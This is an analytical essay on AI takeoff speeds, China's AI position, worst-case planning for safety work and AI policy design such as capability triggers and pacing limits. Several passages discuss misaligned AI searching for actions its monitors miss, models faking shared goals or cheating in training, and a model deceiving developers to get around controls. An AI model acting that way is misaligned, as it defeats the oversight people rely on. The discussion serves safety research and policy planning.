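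The estimate depends on three separate claims about China. The first is that it may well lead in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which the Chinese chipmaker Huawei produces only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and wants tighter controls on chip exports to them, but the less partisan *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* also concludes that China is too far behind in chips to win. These figures are evidence that China is unlikely to lead in 2027, but they are weak evidence about 2045. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) notes that Beijing has strong incentives to build a fully self-reliant chip industry, and that China already leads in physical AI. That could be decisive if later takeoffs depend on building factories quickly.

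The next claim is that the leading country will dominate the rest. Taylor's figures imply a 95% chance of this in 2027 and 85% at the later dates, while MacAskill's fall from 90% to 60%. These estimates look high. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a country with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might fail. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulated competition between a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions. In some simulations, technology spread and the follower caught up, but in others even a modest lead grew into extreme economic dominance. If dominance by either country is less likely than Taylor and MacAskill think, it matters less which country leads.

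The remaining claim is that Chinese dominance would lead to a worse future. Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD (2025), defends it in *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*. Delaney accepts that people ruled by the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) might live fairly well, but expects such a society to miss most of the possible value. He argues that liberal societies are better at taking new moral ideas seriously, such as concern for animals. Erich Grunewald, in a comment on *Why should I assume CCP AGI is worse than USG AGI*, adds that censorship would make it harder for the world to learn about reckless decisions and early warnings.

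*China won't win the AI race* argues instead that an American victory would probably entrench an oligarchy, given how unequally the country shares its wealth. In a reply to OscarD, Wei Dai leans slightly towards a future led by the CCP, partly because belief in eternal punishment is more common in the West. David Althaus answered with a survey in which 16–19% of Chinese respondents consistently endorsed eternal extreme punishment, compared with 10–14% of Americans. Dai questioned whether the Chinese participants had answered as carefully as the Americans. Even if they had, a gap this small would be weak evidence about who should shape the future.

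Several arguments in this debate concern the chance of avoiding takeover rather than the value of the future if it is avoided. *China won't win the AI race* suggests that a party determined to keep power would act sooner against an AI that threatened it, while OscarD expects a Chinese lead to leave less time for safety work.

Taylor and MacAskill reasonably expect power to be more concentrated under China's present system. But for their 2045 figures, they also assume that the political differences between the two countries will last another two decades, which is much harder to defend.

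### From dates to takeoff speeds

If a fast takeoff and a moderate takeoff begin in the same year, China is equally well placed at the start of both. The moderate one is still likely to lead to a better future, because institutions would have more time to respond to problems such as an attempted coup.

By a rough calculation from Taylor's figures, preventing a takeover would be worth 14% to 43% more in a moderate takeoff than in a fast one. This assumes that the chances of American and Chinese dominance stay at their 2027 levels. If a moderate takeoff only lowers the risk of an American coup to its 2035 level, the value of the future rises from 0.21 to 0.24. If it also improves values and reflection to their 2035 levels, the value rises to 0.30.

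This correction hardly weakens the argument from neglect when the difference in effort is large. In the earlier invented example, an extra researcher-year was worth 180 times as much in a fast takeoff, or 11 times as much if the field had grown substantially beforehand. Dividing by 1.43 reduces these figures to 126 and 8. The correction could change a researcher's choice only when the other estimates are nearly equal.

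A long takeoff would have some of the same effects as a later one. If takeoff began in 2027 and lasted eight years, China would have until 2035 to catch up, and the country leading at the start might no longer lead at the end.

A plateau would also add years in which other catastrophes could happen. MacAskill's estimate of the chance of avoiding them falls by 1.5 percentage points from each date to the next, or less than 0.2 points a year. At that rate, a ten-year plateau would reduce the value of the future by under 2%. The loss could be much larger if AI near human level gave many more people the ability to build biological weapons throughout those ten years.

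## What is lost by planning for the worst case?

Worst-case planning means choosing what to do as if the most dangerous credible scenario were the real one, which in AI safety is usually a fast takeoff. The argument from neglect also favours work on fast takeoffs, but it depends on how likely they are. A worst-case planner ignores the odds and may give up much of the good that the same people and money could have done. Safety researchers have sound reasons to use worst-case thinking in parts of their work, but few of those reasons support building a whole plan around a fast takeoff.

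### When worst-case thinking makes sense

Shlegeris wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* because people often confuse several reasons for assuming the worst. One reason is that an adversary may be searching for flaws. Suppose ten clever people check every action proposed by a misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals conflict with its developers'. Even if only a tiny fraction of actions would be disastrous, the AI will look for one that the checkers miss, and blocking some of those actions achieves little if others remain. The designers should therefore assume that the AI will find any weakness they leave.

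A misaligned AI would look for weaknesses during a ten-year takeoff as well as a faster one, which is a reason to design systems carefully at any takeoff speed. But nobody is choosing the speed to defeat the planners, so the argument about adversaries is not a reason to assume a fast takeoff. Shlegeris accepts that argument but puts less weight on fast takeoffs than Yudkowsky does.

Sometimes most of the possibilities are bad even though nothing is searching for the bad ones. Some researchers think that training has more ways to produce a deceptive AI than a reliably safe one. But training isn't a search for dangerous models, so the risk depends on how common they are. If half of the models it might find were safe, developers would have a 50% chance of getting a safe one. Likewise, if nearly all plausible assumptions about AI research led to a fast takeoff, planners should expect one. The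 estimates of r and the evidence on compute don't show that nearly all of them do, and whatever they do show is already included in the probability of a fast takeoff.

Cryptographers assume the worst for a different reason. They design codes as if an eavesdropper could read every message, because a code that is secure under that assumption is also secure when nobody is listening. For the same reason, safety researchers sometimes design a training method as if nobody will have tools for seeing inside the model. This reasoning comes closest to supporting a focus on fast takeoffs, since a method for supervising AI researchers that is ready before a three-month takeoff would also be ready before a ten-year one. But a plateau would also bring different problems. Many organisations might have dangerous systems for years, and policies designed for superintelligence could even do harm.

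Effort may also make more difference in bad worlds. The S-shaped success curve implies this for people who think success is likely, but they still have to account for how unlikely those worlds are.

Small risks can also add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will join the team labelling an AI's training data and poison it, but guesses that about 100 other dangers are equally plausible. If each of those 100 independently had a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one would be 39%. It is worth having some people work through such a list. But the list would include dangers from moderate takeoffs and plateaus, so it is a reason to spread effort across scenarios rather than concentrate on one.

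Greenblatt suggests a more general reason, that people's plans tend to be too optimistic. This supports allowing for delays and mistakes in safety work. But it also applies to AI companies' plans, so it is as much a reason to expect a slower takeoff as a more dangerous one.

These reasons call for different replies to the objection that a danger is far-fetched. A designer worried about an adversary can answer that the AI will be looking for such actions. Someone who works on a bad scenario because effort matters most there should agree that it is unlikely. Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft of the post, separates the two cases by asking whether things will go badly, and whether to focus on the worlds where they do. The argument from neglect bears only on the second question, so people who rely on it have no reason to exaggerate the odds of a fast takeoff.

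### Three projects and three ways to choose

The following example, which uses invented numbers, shows how much a worst-case planner can lose. Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects. Project A prepares leading AI companies to supervise their systems during the first weeks of a fast takeoff. Project B develops a general method for detecting deception by AI. Project C spends ten years training inspectors and regulators. Success means avoiding a permanent catastrophe.

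| | Fast takeoff | Moderate takeoff | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the scenario | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of success without extra work | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Percentage points added by A | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Percentage points added by B | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Percentage points added by C | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Each project is the best one in some scenario. The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that researchers almost all agree on rejecting an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. But they have no agreed way to choose among the options that remain. Three rules are common:

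- **Expected value:** multiply each gain by the probability of its scenario, add up the results and choose the largest total.
- **Maximin:** choose the option whose worst outcome is the least bad.
- **Minimax regret:** for each scenario, work out how far an option falls short of the best one available, which is its regret, and choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Project | Expected gain | Worst chance of success | Largest regret |
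|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 points | 40% | 8 points, in a plateau |
| B | 5.6 points | 33% | 7 points, in a fast takeoff |
| C | 4.9 points | 30% | 10 points, in a fast takeoff |

A planner who uses maximin chooses A, because a fast takeoff is the worst scenario whichever project gets the money, and A helps most there. The other two rules favour B. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse maximin with minimax regret, although the two lead to the same choice only in special cases.

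Worst-case planning, or maximin, favours A, which in this example means giving up 2.6 of the 5.6 points that B would add. Maximin favours A whatever the odds, so the loss would be larger if a fast takeoff were less likely. If its chance were 1% and the other two scenarios kept the same odds relative to each other, A would add 1.3 points and B would add 6.2.

A has the higher expected value only if the chance of a fast takeoff is above 5/12, or about 42%, because A adds 7 points more than B if takeoff is fast and, on average, 5 points fewer if it isn't. That threshold is within the range of informed opinion, since Davidson and Houlden's figures for a takeoff of under a year run from 20% to 60%. People near the top of that range should choose A because they think a fast takeoff is likely, not because it is the worst case.

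Maximin also depends heavily on which scenarios the planner includes. Suppose the funder adds a one-day takeoff in which the chance of success is 5% and none of the projects helps. The worst-case chance of success is then 5% for all three projects, so maximin no longer gives any reason to prefer A. The result also depends on whether the funder measures the final chance of success or the points each project adds to it. Measured by points added in the original scenarios, B has the best worst case, because it always adds at least 3 points while A and C each add nothing in one scenario.

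Minimax regret may appeal to people who distrust forecasts, since it doesn't use probabilities either. Dominitz and Manski object to methods that require researchers to state probabilities they have little credible basis for. In the example, someone with this objection can still use minimax regret to choose B. But adding a new option can reverse how the rule ranks the existing ones. Suppose a fourth project becomes available that would add 12 points in a fast takeoff and nothing otherwise. B's largest regret rises from 7 to 9 while A's stays at 8, so A now ranks above B even though neither project has changed.

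Much less is lost by planning for the worst case when one plan does well in every case. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models an AI lab that divides its compute among making models stronger, making them safer and serving customers. One approach moves compute from customers to safety research, mostly early in the takeoff. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51% if it would otherwise be 75%, and to 14% if it would otherwise be 25%. Both results are within one percentage point of the best plan tested, so a planner who assumed the higher risk would lose almost nothing if the lower figure were right.

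Gan also uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division of compute before anyone knows how safety research will work. Committing early loses little in the cases tested, unless safety research also makes models more capable. But in Gan's scenario, takeoff takes 18 months at full speed, so these results are of little use for judging plans that must also work in a plateau.

### Slow projects that never start

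The example assumes that all three projects can begin whenever the funder wants. But if people plan for a fast takeoff for several years and turn out to be wrong, they can't recover the lost time. Forethought argues that people therefore can't always postpone work for longer timelines without losing something, and points out that politicians can use state offices as stepping stones to more influential ones. A supporter who wants an experienced ally in national government in 2036 may need to back a junior candidate now, because extra money in 2035 can't replace a decade of experience.

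In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says he thinks the field already puts too much of its effort into plans that help only if AGI arrives within ten years. His claim is only an impression, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) did cut back its theoretical work after growing pessimistic about finishing it in time, and in 2023 it started moving into policy and public communication. MIRI (2024) said in an end-of-year update that its own and others' alignment research had gone far too slowly to prevent disaster.

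MIRI considers extinction extremely likely unless governments halt frontier AI research. If that is right, its decision makes sense under any of the three rules. But if AI levels off near human ability for a decade, the field will have lost years of theoretical work from one of its leading supporters.

Slow research may be useful even in a fast takeoff. Vladimir Nesov's 2025 post *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* argues that when AI takes over alignment research, it can continue from where people stopped. A half-finished theory could help people give the AI better instructions and judge whether it is making progress. This is a good reason to keep some theorists at work even if they won't finish in time. The argument doesn't apply to a young politician, because an AI can't complete a political career on someone's behalf.

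In a comment on Ord's Forethought essay, Greenblatt argues the opposite, that most people should focus on short timelines. He expects work designed for short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, whereas work designed for long timelines tends to help less if AI comes soon. If work designed for a fast takeoff also remains fairly useful in a slower one, worst-case planning loses less than the example suggests. Project A would match B if it added 4.5 points in each of the slower scenarios, 45% of what it adds in a fast takeoff. Research on how to supervise AI researchers might well keep that much of its value, but an emergency plan built around the staff and computer systems of today's leading companies probably wouldn't.

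### Methods rejected too early

Worst-case thinking can also lead researchers to reject methods that would work on weaker systems. Some alignment researchers test an idea by looking for any plausible story in which it leads to disaster, including stories about AI far more capable than people. If they find one, they drop the idea or change it.

Training AI on human feedback fails the worst-case test, because a highly capable AI could write a report that people rate well because they can't see what is wrong with it. Yet training on human feedback has been central to companies' safety research, and the field would have missed it if it had funded only ideas that passed the test.

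Suppose two monitoring systems each catch 80% of an AI's dangerous actions, and their misses are independent. Together they catch 96%. A superintelligence might find a kind of action that both miss and use it every time, so a worst-case planner may count the monitors as no protection. But an AI near human level may be unable to find such an action, and then catching 96% would be a large improvement.

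Shlegeris says that solving the hard case first makes sense only if the hard case might have a solution. If the assumptions are so pessimistic that nothing can work, the researcher learns that but has no method for the easier cases. The cryptographers' approach worked because codes that met their demanding standard turned out to exist.

Still, recent success with weaker systems doesn't show that the same methods will work on stronger ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes models that pretended to share their developers' goals, and others that learned to cheat during training and then misbehaved much more broadly. According to the post, these are the easy version of the problem. If so, researchers should apply the worst-case test to any method meant to control superintelligence, but not to methods for the systems that will exist during a plateau.

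### What happens when the date passes?

People who plan for a fast takeoff often warn the public about it too. A warning that names a date can look foolish afterwards even if it was reasonable at the time. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff happening in 2027. In November 2025 they added a note saying that 2027 had been the most likely single year, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. A forecast can peak in 2027 and still have more than half of its probability in later years.

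Few members of the public will remember that distinction. In the comments on Ord's Forethought essay, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors on the scenario explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's middle estimate when they began writing. By the time it moved to 2028, the draft was nearly final and changing the dates would have taken a lot of work. A reader objects that if 2027 passes uneventfully, many people will decide that these forecasters are always wrong. Another replies that it is prudent to warn people about a serious danger that may come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

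The predicted date could still prove correct. It seemed to be slipping in February 2026, when Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at the current pace the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of the acceleration they now believe has happened below 4%. Because forecasts can change this much in three months, it is unwise to stake a field's reputation on a single year.

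*Consider chilling out in 2028* proposes that people seriously reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared. That would be reasonable for anyone whose worry depends on a very early date, but a quiet 2028 would be weak evidence against later danger. Even Kokotajlo, in his early 2026 forecast, put most of his probability on 2029 or later.

If the dangerous period began in 2032, a loss of credibility could come at a bad time, because governments would have to act just after a prediction had seemed to fail. Officials who had supported early warnings might be reluctant to support new ones. The damage might be small if AI kept improving visibly, because people could see for themselves why others had worried. It would be greater if a fast takeoff followed a plateau, because there might be little sign of danger until late.

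Forecasters can reduce this loss without playing down the danger. In the same comments, Ord suggests telling people that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. That message gives governments a reason to prepare now, and an uneventful 2027 wouldn't prove it wrong.

### Extinction cannot be undone

Defenders of worst-case planning can reply that people recover from wasted money and damaged reputations, but not from extinction. In the debate with Benson-Tilsen, Demski similarly argues that researchers working to make AI more capable can try again whenever they fail, but that once AI is superintelligent, the first safety problem people miss could kill everyone.

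Irreversibility doesn't change the ranking of the three projects. Success already means avoiding a permanent catastrophe, so an extra penalty for irreversibility would count the same harm twice. A point added in a plateau prevents the same loss as a point added in a fast takeoff. If avoiding extinction is worth a million times more than the funder first thought, all three projects become a million times more valuable, and B is still the best. In Gan's model, loss of human control is likewise permanent, and the aim is to make it as unlikely as possible.

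The ranking can change if some failures are worse than others. Suppose the example's failures also include disasters that people could recover from, and that every failure in a fast takeoff is permanent. A would then prevent more permanent failures than B if fewer than 35% of failures in the two slower scenarios were permanent. B would still prevent more if every plateau failure were recoverable but all other failures were permanent. An AI takeover is permanent by definition, however fast the takeoff, so this argument for A works only if most failures in slower scenarios are other disasters, such as pandemics or wars.

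Irreversibility can also affect the order of work. Suppose a funder will pay for both A and B, but can start only one now and must wait five years to start the other. If a fast takeoff happens in the meantime, the second project can never start. Assume that the gains add up and that a project loses nothing by waiting if takeoff is slower. Starting with A then adds an expected 8.0 points, compared with 6.6 for starting with B. But if B would lose more than 28% of its value by waiting in the slower scenarios, B should come first. The advantage of starting with A also depends on having few other good projects to start later, since B followed by C would add 10.5 points.

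## Which policies help in one scenario and do harm in another?

The three projects in the last example could waste a funder's money, but none made a catastrophe more likely. Laws about who may build or use powerful AI can make one more likely. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some policies reduce the danger if AI becomes superintelligent but increase it if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet.

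Their main example is nonproliferation, or limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI. If AI may become superintelligent, this looks attractive because governments can watch a handful of companies more easily than thousands. If AI is ordinary, the main dangers come from people who use it to attack or exploit others. In that case, nonproliferation does harm by concentrating power in a few companies and creating single points of failure. When many products rely on one model, a flaw in that model exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread across many computers in the 2000s.

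Open release has the opposite effect. A developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that anyone can run or change it. This spreads power and helps more people build defences, but nobody can recall the model if it proves dangerous.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as an ordinary technology, expect it to become far more advanced than it was in 2025, but they think its effects will take decades even if the underlying methods improve quickly. A plateau is the closest scenario to this view, though not quite the same, because it gives institutions years to adapt. In an article written jointly with three *AI 2027* authors, they also accept that AI as good as top experts at virtually everything would not be normal if it arrived within a decade (Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*). Much of their dispute with *AI 2027* is therefore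 about which scenario is coming.

### Why a compromise can fail

Narayanan and Kapoor think the middle course that policymakers usually seek between two camps works for dividing research money but not for policies such as nonproliferation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that strict limits on access would cut the risk of catastrophe by 4 percentage points in a fast takeoff and raise it by 2 in a plateau. Limits at half strength might cut the risk by 2 points in a fast takeoff and raise it by 1 in a plateau, so they would still do harm in a plateau. Leaving moderate takeoffs aside, limits of any strength would lower the average risk only if a fast takeoff were more than half as likely as a plateau.

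Some compromises can still be reasonable. Someone using minimax regret would choose limits at two-thirds strength in this example, because that reduces the largest regret to 1.3 points. But partial containment may not work, because once one developer publishes a model's weights or a thief steals them, anyone can have the model. Limits that only some developers obey might achieve nothing in a fast takeoff and still protect the largest companies from competition in a plateau.

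Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that governments could enforce full-strength limits. Many organisations already share their code, data and training methods, and training a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Monitoring data centres becomes less practical as developers need fewer chips.

### Four groups of resilience policies

They would rather governments concentrate on resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, whatever caused it. They divide the measures into four groups:

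- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to act, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers, technical expertise in government and international cooperation
- direct defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI
- spreading AI and authority over it, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

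They call the first three groups "no regret" policies, which should help whatever AI becomes. The fourth would help if AI is ordinary but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

A "no regret" policy can still achieve little. Fairer labour markets would hardly matter in a fast takeoff that began next year, and officials who spent the year on them would have less time for other work. Helping defenders to use AI, a measure in the third group, could backfire because it assumes that the AI is on their side. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* points out that there is no defence if the attackers' and the defenders' systems are both misaligned. In the worst branch of *AI 2027*, American and Chinese systems built to oppose each other strike a deal.

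There is also an economic argument for resilience. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues that damaging AI accidents will probably become a normal part of life, so countries should compete on AI's benefits minus the cost of the damage. Suppose one country adopts advanced AI now and gains $100 billion a year but loses $40 billion of it to accidents and attacks. A more resilient country starts two years later, gains the same amount each year and loses only $20 billion. After eight years, the second country's total net gain overtakes the first's. It would have that much time in a plateau but not in a fast takeoff. Jackson's scenarios lie between abundance and extinction, so they don't show that resilience could stop an AI takeover.

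### Limits on the leaders

The AI Futures Project expects the leading companies to build dangerous AI long before open developers do, so it would restrict those companies first or seek treaties under which countries slow down together. It argues that these limits would reduce both the risk of takeover and the concentration of power, and would help open developers catch up. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving the companies unregulated, and says that hardly anyone in AI safety does.

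This reply works better for a cap on how fast the leaders may advance than for a licence that costs tens of millions of dollars. The cap narrows the gap between the leaders and everyone else, while the licence widens it because newcomers can't pay. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about concentrated power therefore applies much more to the licence.

The group also questions whether spreading AI widely would help governments respond to a shock. It asks whether a government that needed to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find this easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The comparison is fair for a danger that officials can stop by giving orders, but less useful for a software flaw that thousands of organisations have to repair separately, because then it helps if many people have good tools.

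Still, the two sides agree on many policies. In the Asterisk article, both support independent audits, transparency about safety measures, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that a secret burst of rapid AI progress would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one. The AI Futures Project describes its opponents as perhaps 75% allies.

### When is intervention "extraordinary"?

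In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan answer the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify "extraordinary" government action. They offer three tests. An intervention is more extraordinary if:

- it restricts people because of harm that nobody has yet demonstrated
- it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm
- it bypasses the normal process of government, for example through emergency powers or executive orders

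The more of these apply, the stronger the justification should be. The essay describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

The second test suits misuse better than takeover. A company that sells a general tool is not directly responsible when a criminal misuses it, but it is as responsible as anyone if its own system escapes its control.

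The third test involves a trade-off with speed. Illinois passed a law that requires large AI developers to have independent audits, starting in 2028. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's AI task force has told developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The Illinois requirement has more democratic authority, but a fast takeoff could be over before its first audit.

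Kapoor and Narayanan also think that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the enriched uranium needed for nuclear weapons, and that open models are at most a few months behind the leading ones. They may underrate chips as a bottleneck. In *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), The Business Times cites unnamed sources who say that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips overseas. Chip controls can slow the training of new models, but they can't take back models that people have already downloaded.

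The Knight First Amendment Institute essay accepts that restricting access might give defenders a few months to prepare. Three months is 2.5% of a ten-year plateau. It would double the time available in a three-month takeoff if restricting access delayed the takeoff, but withholding a model from the public doesn't stop its developer from using it to build the next one. Delaying public release would therefore help hospitals and banks prepare for hackers but give safety researchers no extra time before superintelligence.

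### The cyber evidence of 2026

Hacking provides the best test so far because people tried both approaches in 2026. In April Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The selected organisations therefore got a head start of about two months.

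Open models were also improving quickly. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from its new model's training, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so this offset only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot published the new model's weights in November.

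Cyberattacks rose sharply in the autumn. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

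This is good evidence for resilience, though an agency can't count undetected attacks, which may be the most skilful. It is also evidence against both open release, which gave attackers cheap tools, and restricted access, which resellers got around.

The defence was weakest at repairing flaws. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that maintainers had been told about. Only about 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the rest may be minor, but a head start helps little if nobody has time to fix the flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan call Project Glasswing important but insufficient, and want help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that can't defend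 themselves. The low share of recorded fixes suggests that much of this help should fund repairs rather than further searches.

Delay is more valuable when a remedy already exists. In early December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that the companies' unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that newer US standards were unaffected, and they kept their methods secret, which gives organisations time to switch to those standards.

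All of this concerns people who use AI to carry out attacks. The AI Futures Project thinks ordinary security measures might work indefinitely against AI that never becomes much more capable, but expects them to fail against superintelligence. The year's events are therefore a guide to what might happen in a plateau or the early years of a moderate takeoff, but are of little use for predicting the end of a fast one.

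### Rules that wait for a trigger

A conditional rule imposes duties only when AI reaches a stated capability. For example, a law might require a company to accept government inspectors once its AI can do the work of its research staff. If AI never gets that far, companies pay for little more than the tests for that capability. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inspections would cost the industry $1 billion a year and testing $50 million. If AI stayed below the trigger for ten years, the conditional rule would cost $0.5 billion, compared with $10 billion for a permanent inspection system.

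This makes conditional rules attractive to people who disagree about the future, since someone who expects no superintelligence should also expect the rules to cost very little. But a plateau near human performance might be above the trigger. AI that could do a researcher's job would then activate the rule, and companies would pay the full cost of complying throughout the plateau.

Limits on how quickly AI may improve avoid this problem because they hardly restrict companies in a plateau, when AI is barely improving anyway. A waiting period before a company can use a new model for AI research works similarly. Having to use an older model is a serious handicap when models are improving quickly, but matters little once they have levelled off, because the older model is nearly as good. A cap on research compute, however, would restrict companies just as much in a plateau, when they might need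 more experiments to make any progress.

Critics may worry that limits on American companies would let China overtake them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that Chinese companies would slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to imitate and fewer good ideas to steal. That seems plausible while China is behind, but it would stop being true if China took the lead.

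### Current laws and bills

Few current laws or proposals wait for a stated capability.

| Law or bill | What brings its main duties into force | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developing frontier AI; a serious incident | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developing frontier AI with revenue above $500 million; a serious incident | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Being a large frontier developer | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
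| SAFE AI Act (federal draft) | Deploying a frontier model; a finding of danger | Emergency halts almost at once; most other measures after 18 months |
| California, SB 27 (bill) | Spending above $1 billion a year on research and training a very large model | April 2027 |

The state laws mainly require disclosure. Developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). A framework may contain capability triggers, but the company writes them, and several leading companies have already weakened their promises to pause. The duties are light enough to keep during a plateau, and the audits in Illinois will let outsiders check what companies report.

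The SAFE AI Act draft goes much further. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. A federal testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the center ban fully automated AI research. The bill's outline includes "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, and would let states adopt stronger rules, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

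The emergency power can be used only if an official judges a model to be dangerous, and the law doesn't name in advance a capability that would trigger it. Officials also decide whether and when to limit growth. This discretion makes the law easier to adapt, but companies can't know when the limits will apply, and a government that wanted to avoid conflict with them could choose never to impose any.

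By Kapoor and Narayanan's tests, the draft is precautionary but follows the normal process, because Congress would have to pass it. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, which puts the burden on those responsible. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is harder to justify if progress plateaus, because it would require government approval before any advanced model is released. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would be less of a burden but could do less in an emergency.

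### Would the trigger fire in time?

A trigger is useful only if someone notices the capability and can act on it before the danger arrives. Suppose a company takes 14 days to test a model and 15 days to report the result, and officials take another 30 days to decide what to do. The whole process takes 59 days, which is about 4% of a four-year takeoff but about two thirds of a three-month one. Shortening the reporting step from 15 days to 72 hours would save only 12 days.

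Lawmakers could set the trigger lower to allow for the 59-day delay, but AI can improve a great deal in that time. It would gain about 2 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at its usual pace, and about 23 at ten times that pace. If systems became dangerous at a hypothetical score of 190, the trigger would have to be about 167 to allow for the faster pace, and Claude Fable 5.2 has already passed that score. A conditional rule with enough margin for a fast takeoff may therefore have to apply immediately, which would remove the benefit of waiting.

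Some proposals would have governments act too late even in a slower takeoff. Anthropic's confidential draft bill would have let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). While a model is rapidly improving itself inside a company, officials may not yet be able to prove that it threatens any particular harm. Safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

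A better trigger would respond to early signs of trouble. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, as summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), counted it as a critical safety incident if a model deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a planned test, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. But it also gave officials 180 days to write several of the main rules, and that period alone is longer than many fast takeoffs.

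The SAFE AI Act's 18-month wait is a larger problem. If Congress passed it in March 2027, most of its measures would start in September 2028. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's middle estimate for AI that outperforms human AI researchers is now May 2027, and that his co-authors expect it later that year. Even if these estimates are a year too early, the limits on growth would arrive too late for the start of takeoff, and only the emergency power would be available by then.

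California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, comes closer to their forecast. From April 2027 it would cap the share of compute that the largest developers may spend on frontier AI research, and impose a waiting period before they could use a new model for that research. From July a state agency could limit the pace of progress in other ways. The strictness of the cap and the length of the wait haven't been set yet. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses the bill in *RTFB* but would have thought such a bill too risky a year earlier.

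The waiting period directly slows recursive self-improvement. Suppose a takeoff takes five generations of AI, and each takes a month to build the next. If each generation had to wait three months before starting work, the takeoff would take up to 20 months instead of five, though older models could keep doing research during the wait. Under these assumptions, a fast takeoff would become a moderate one. The policy needs no trigger, because the wait applies to every new model.

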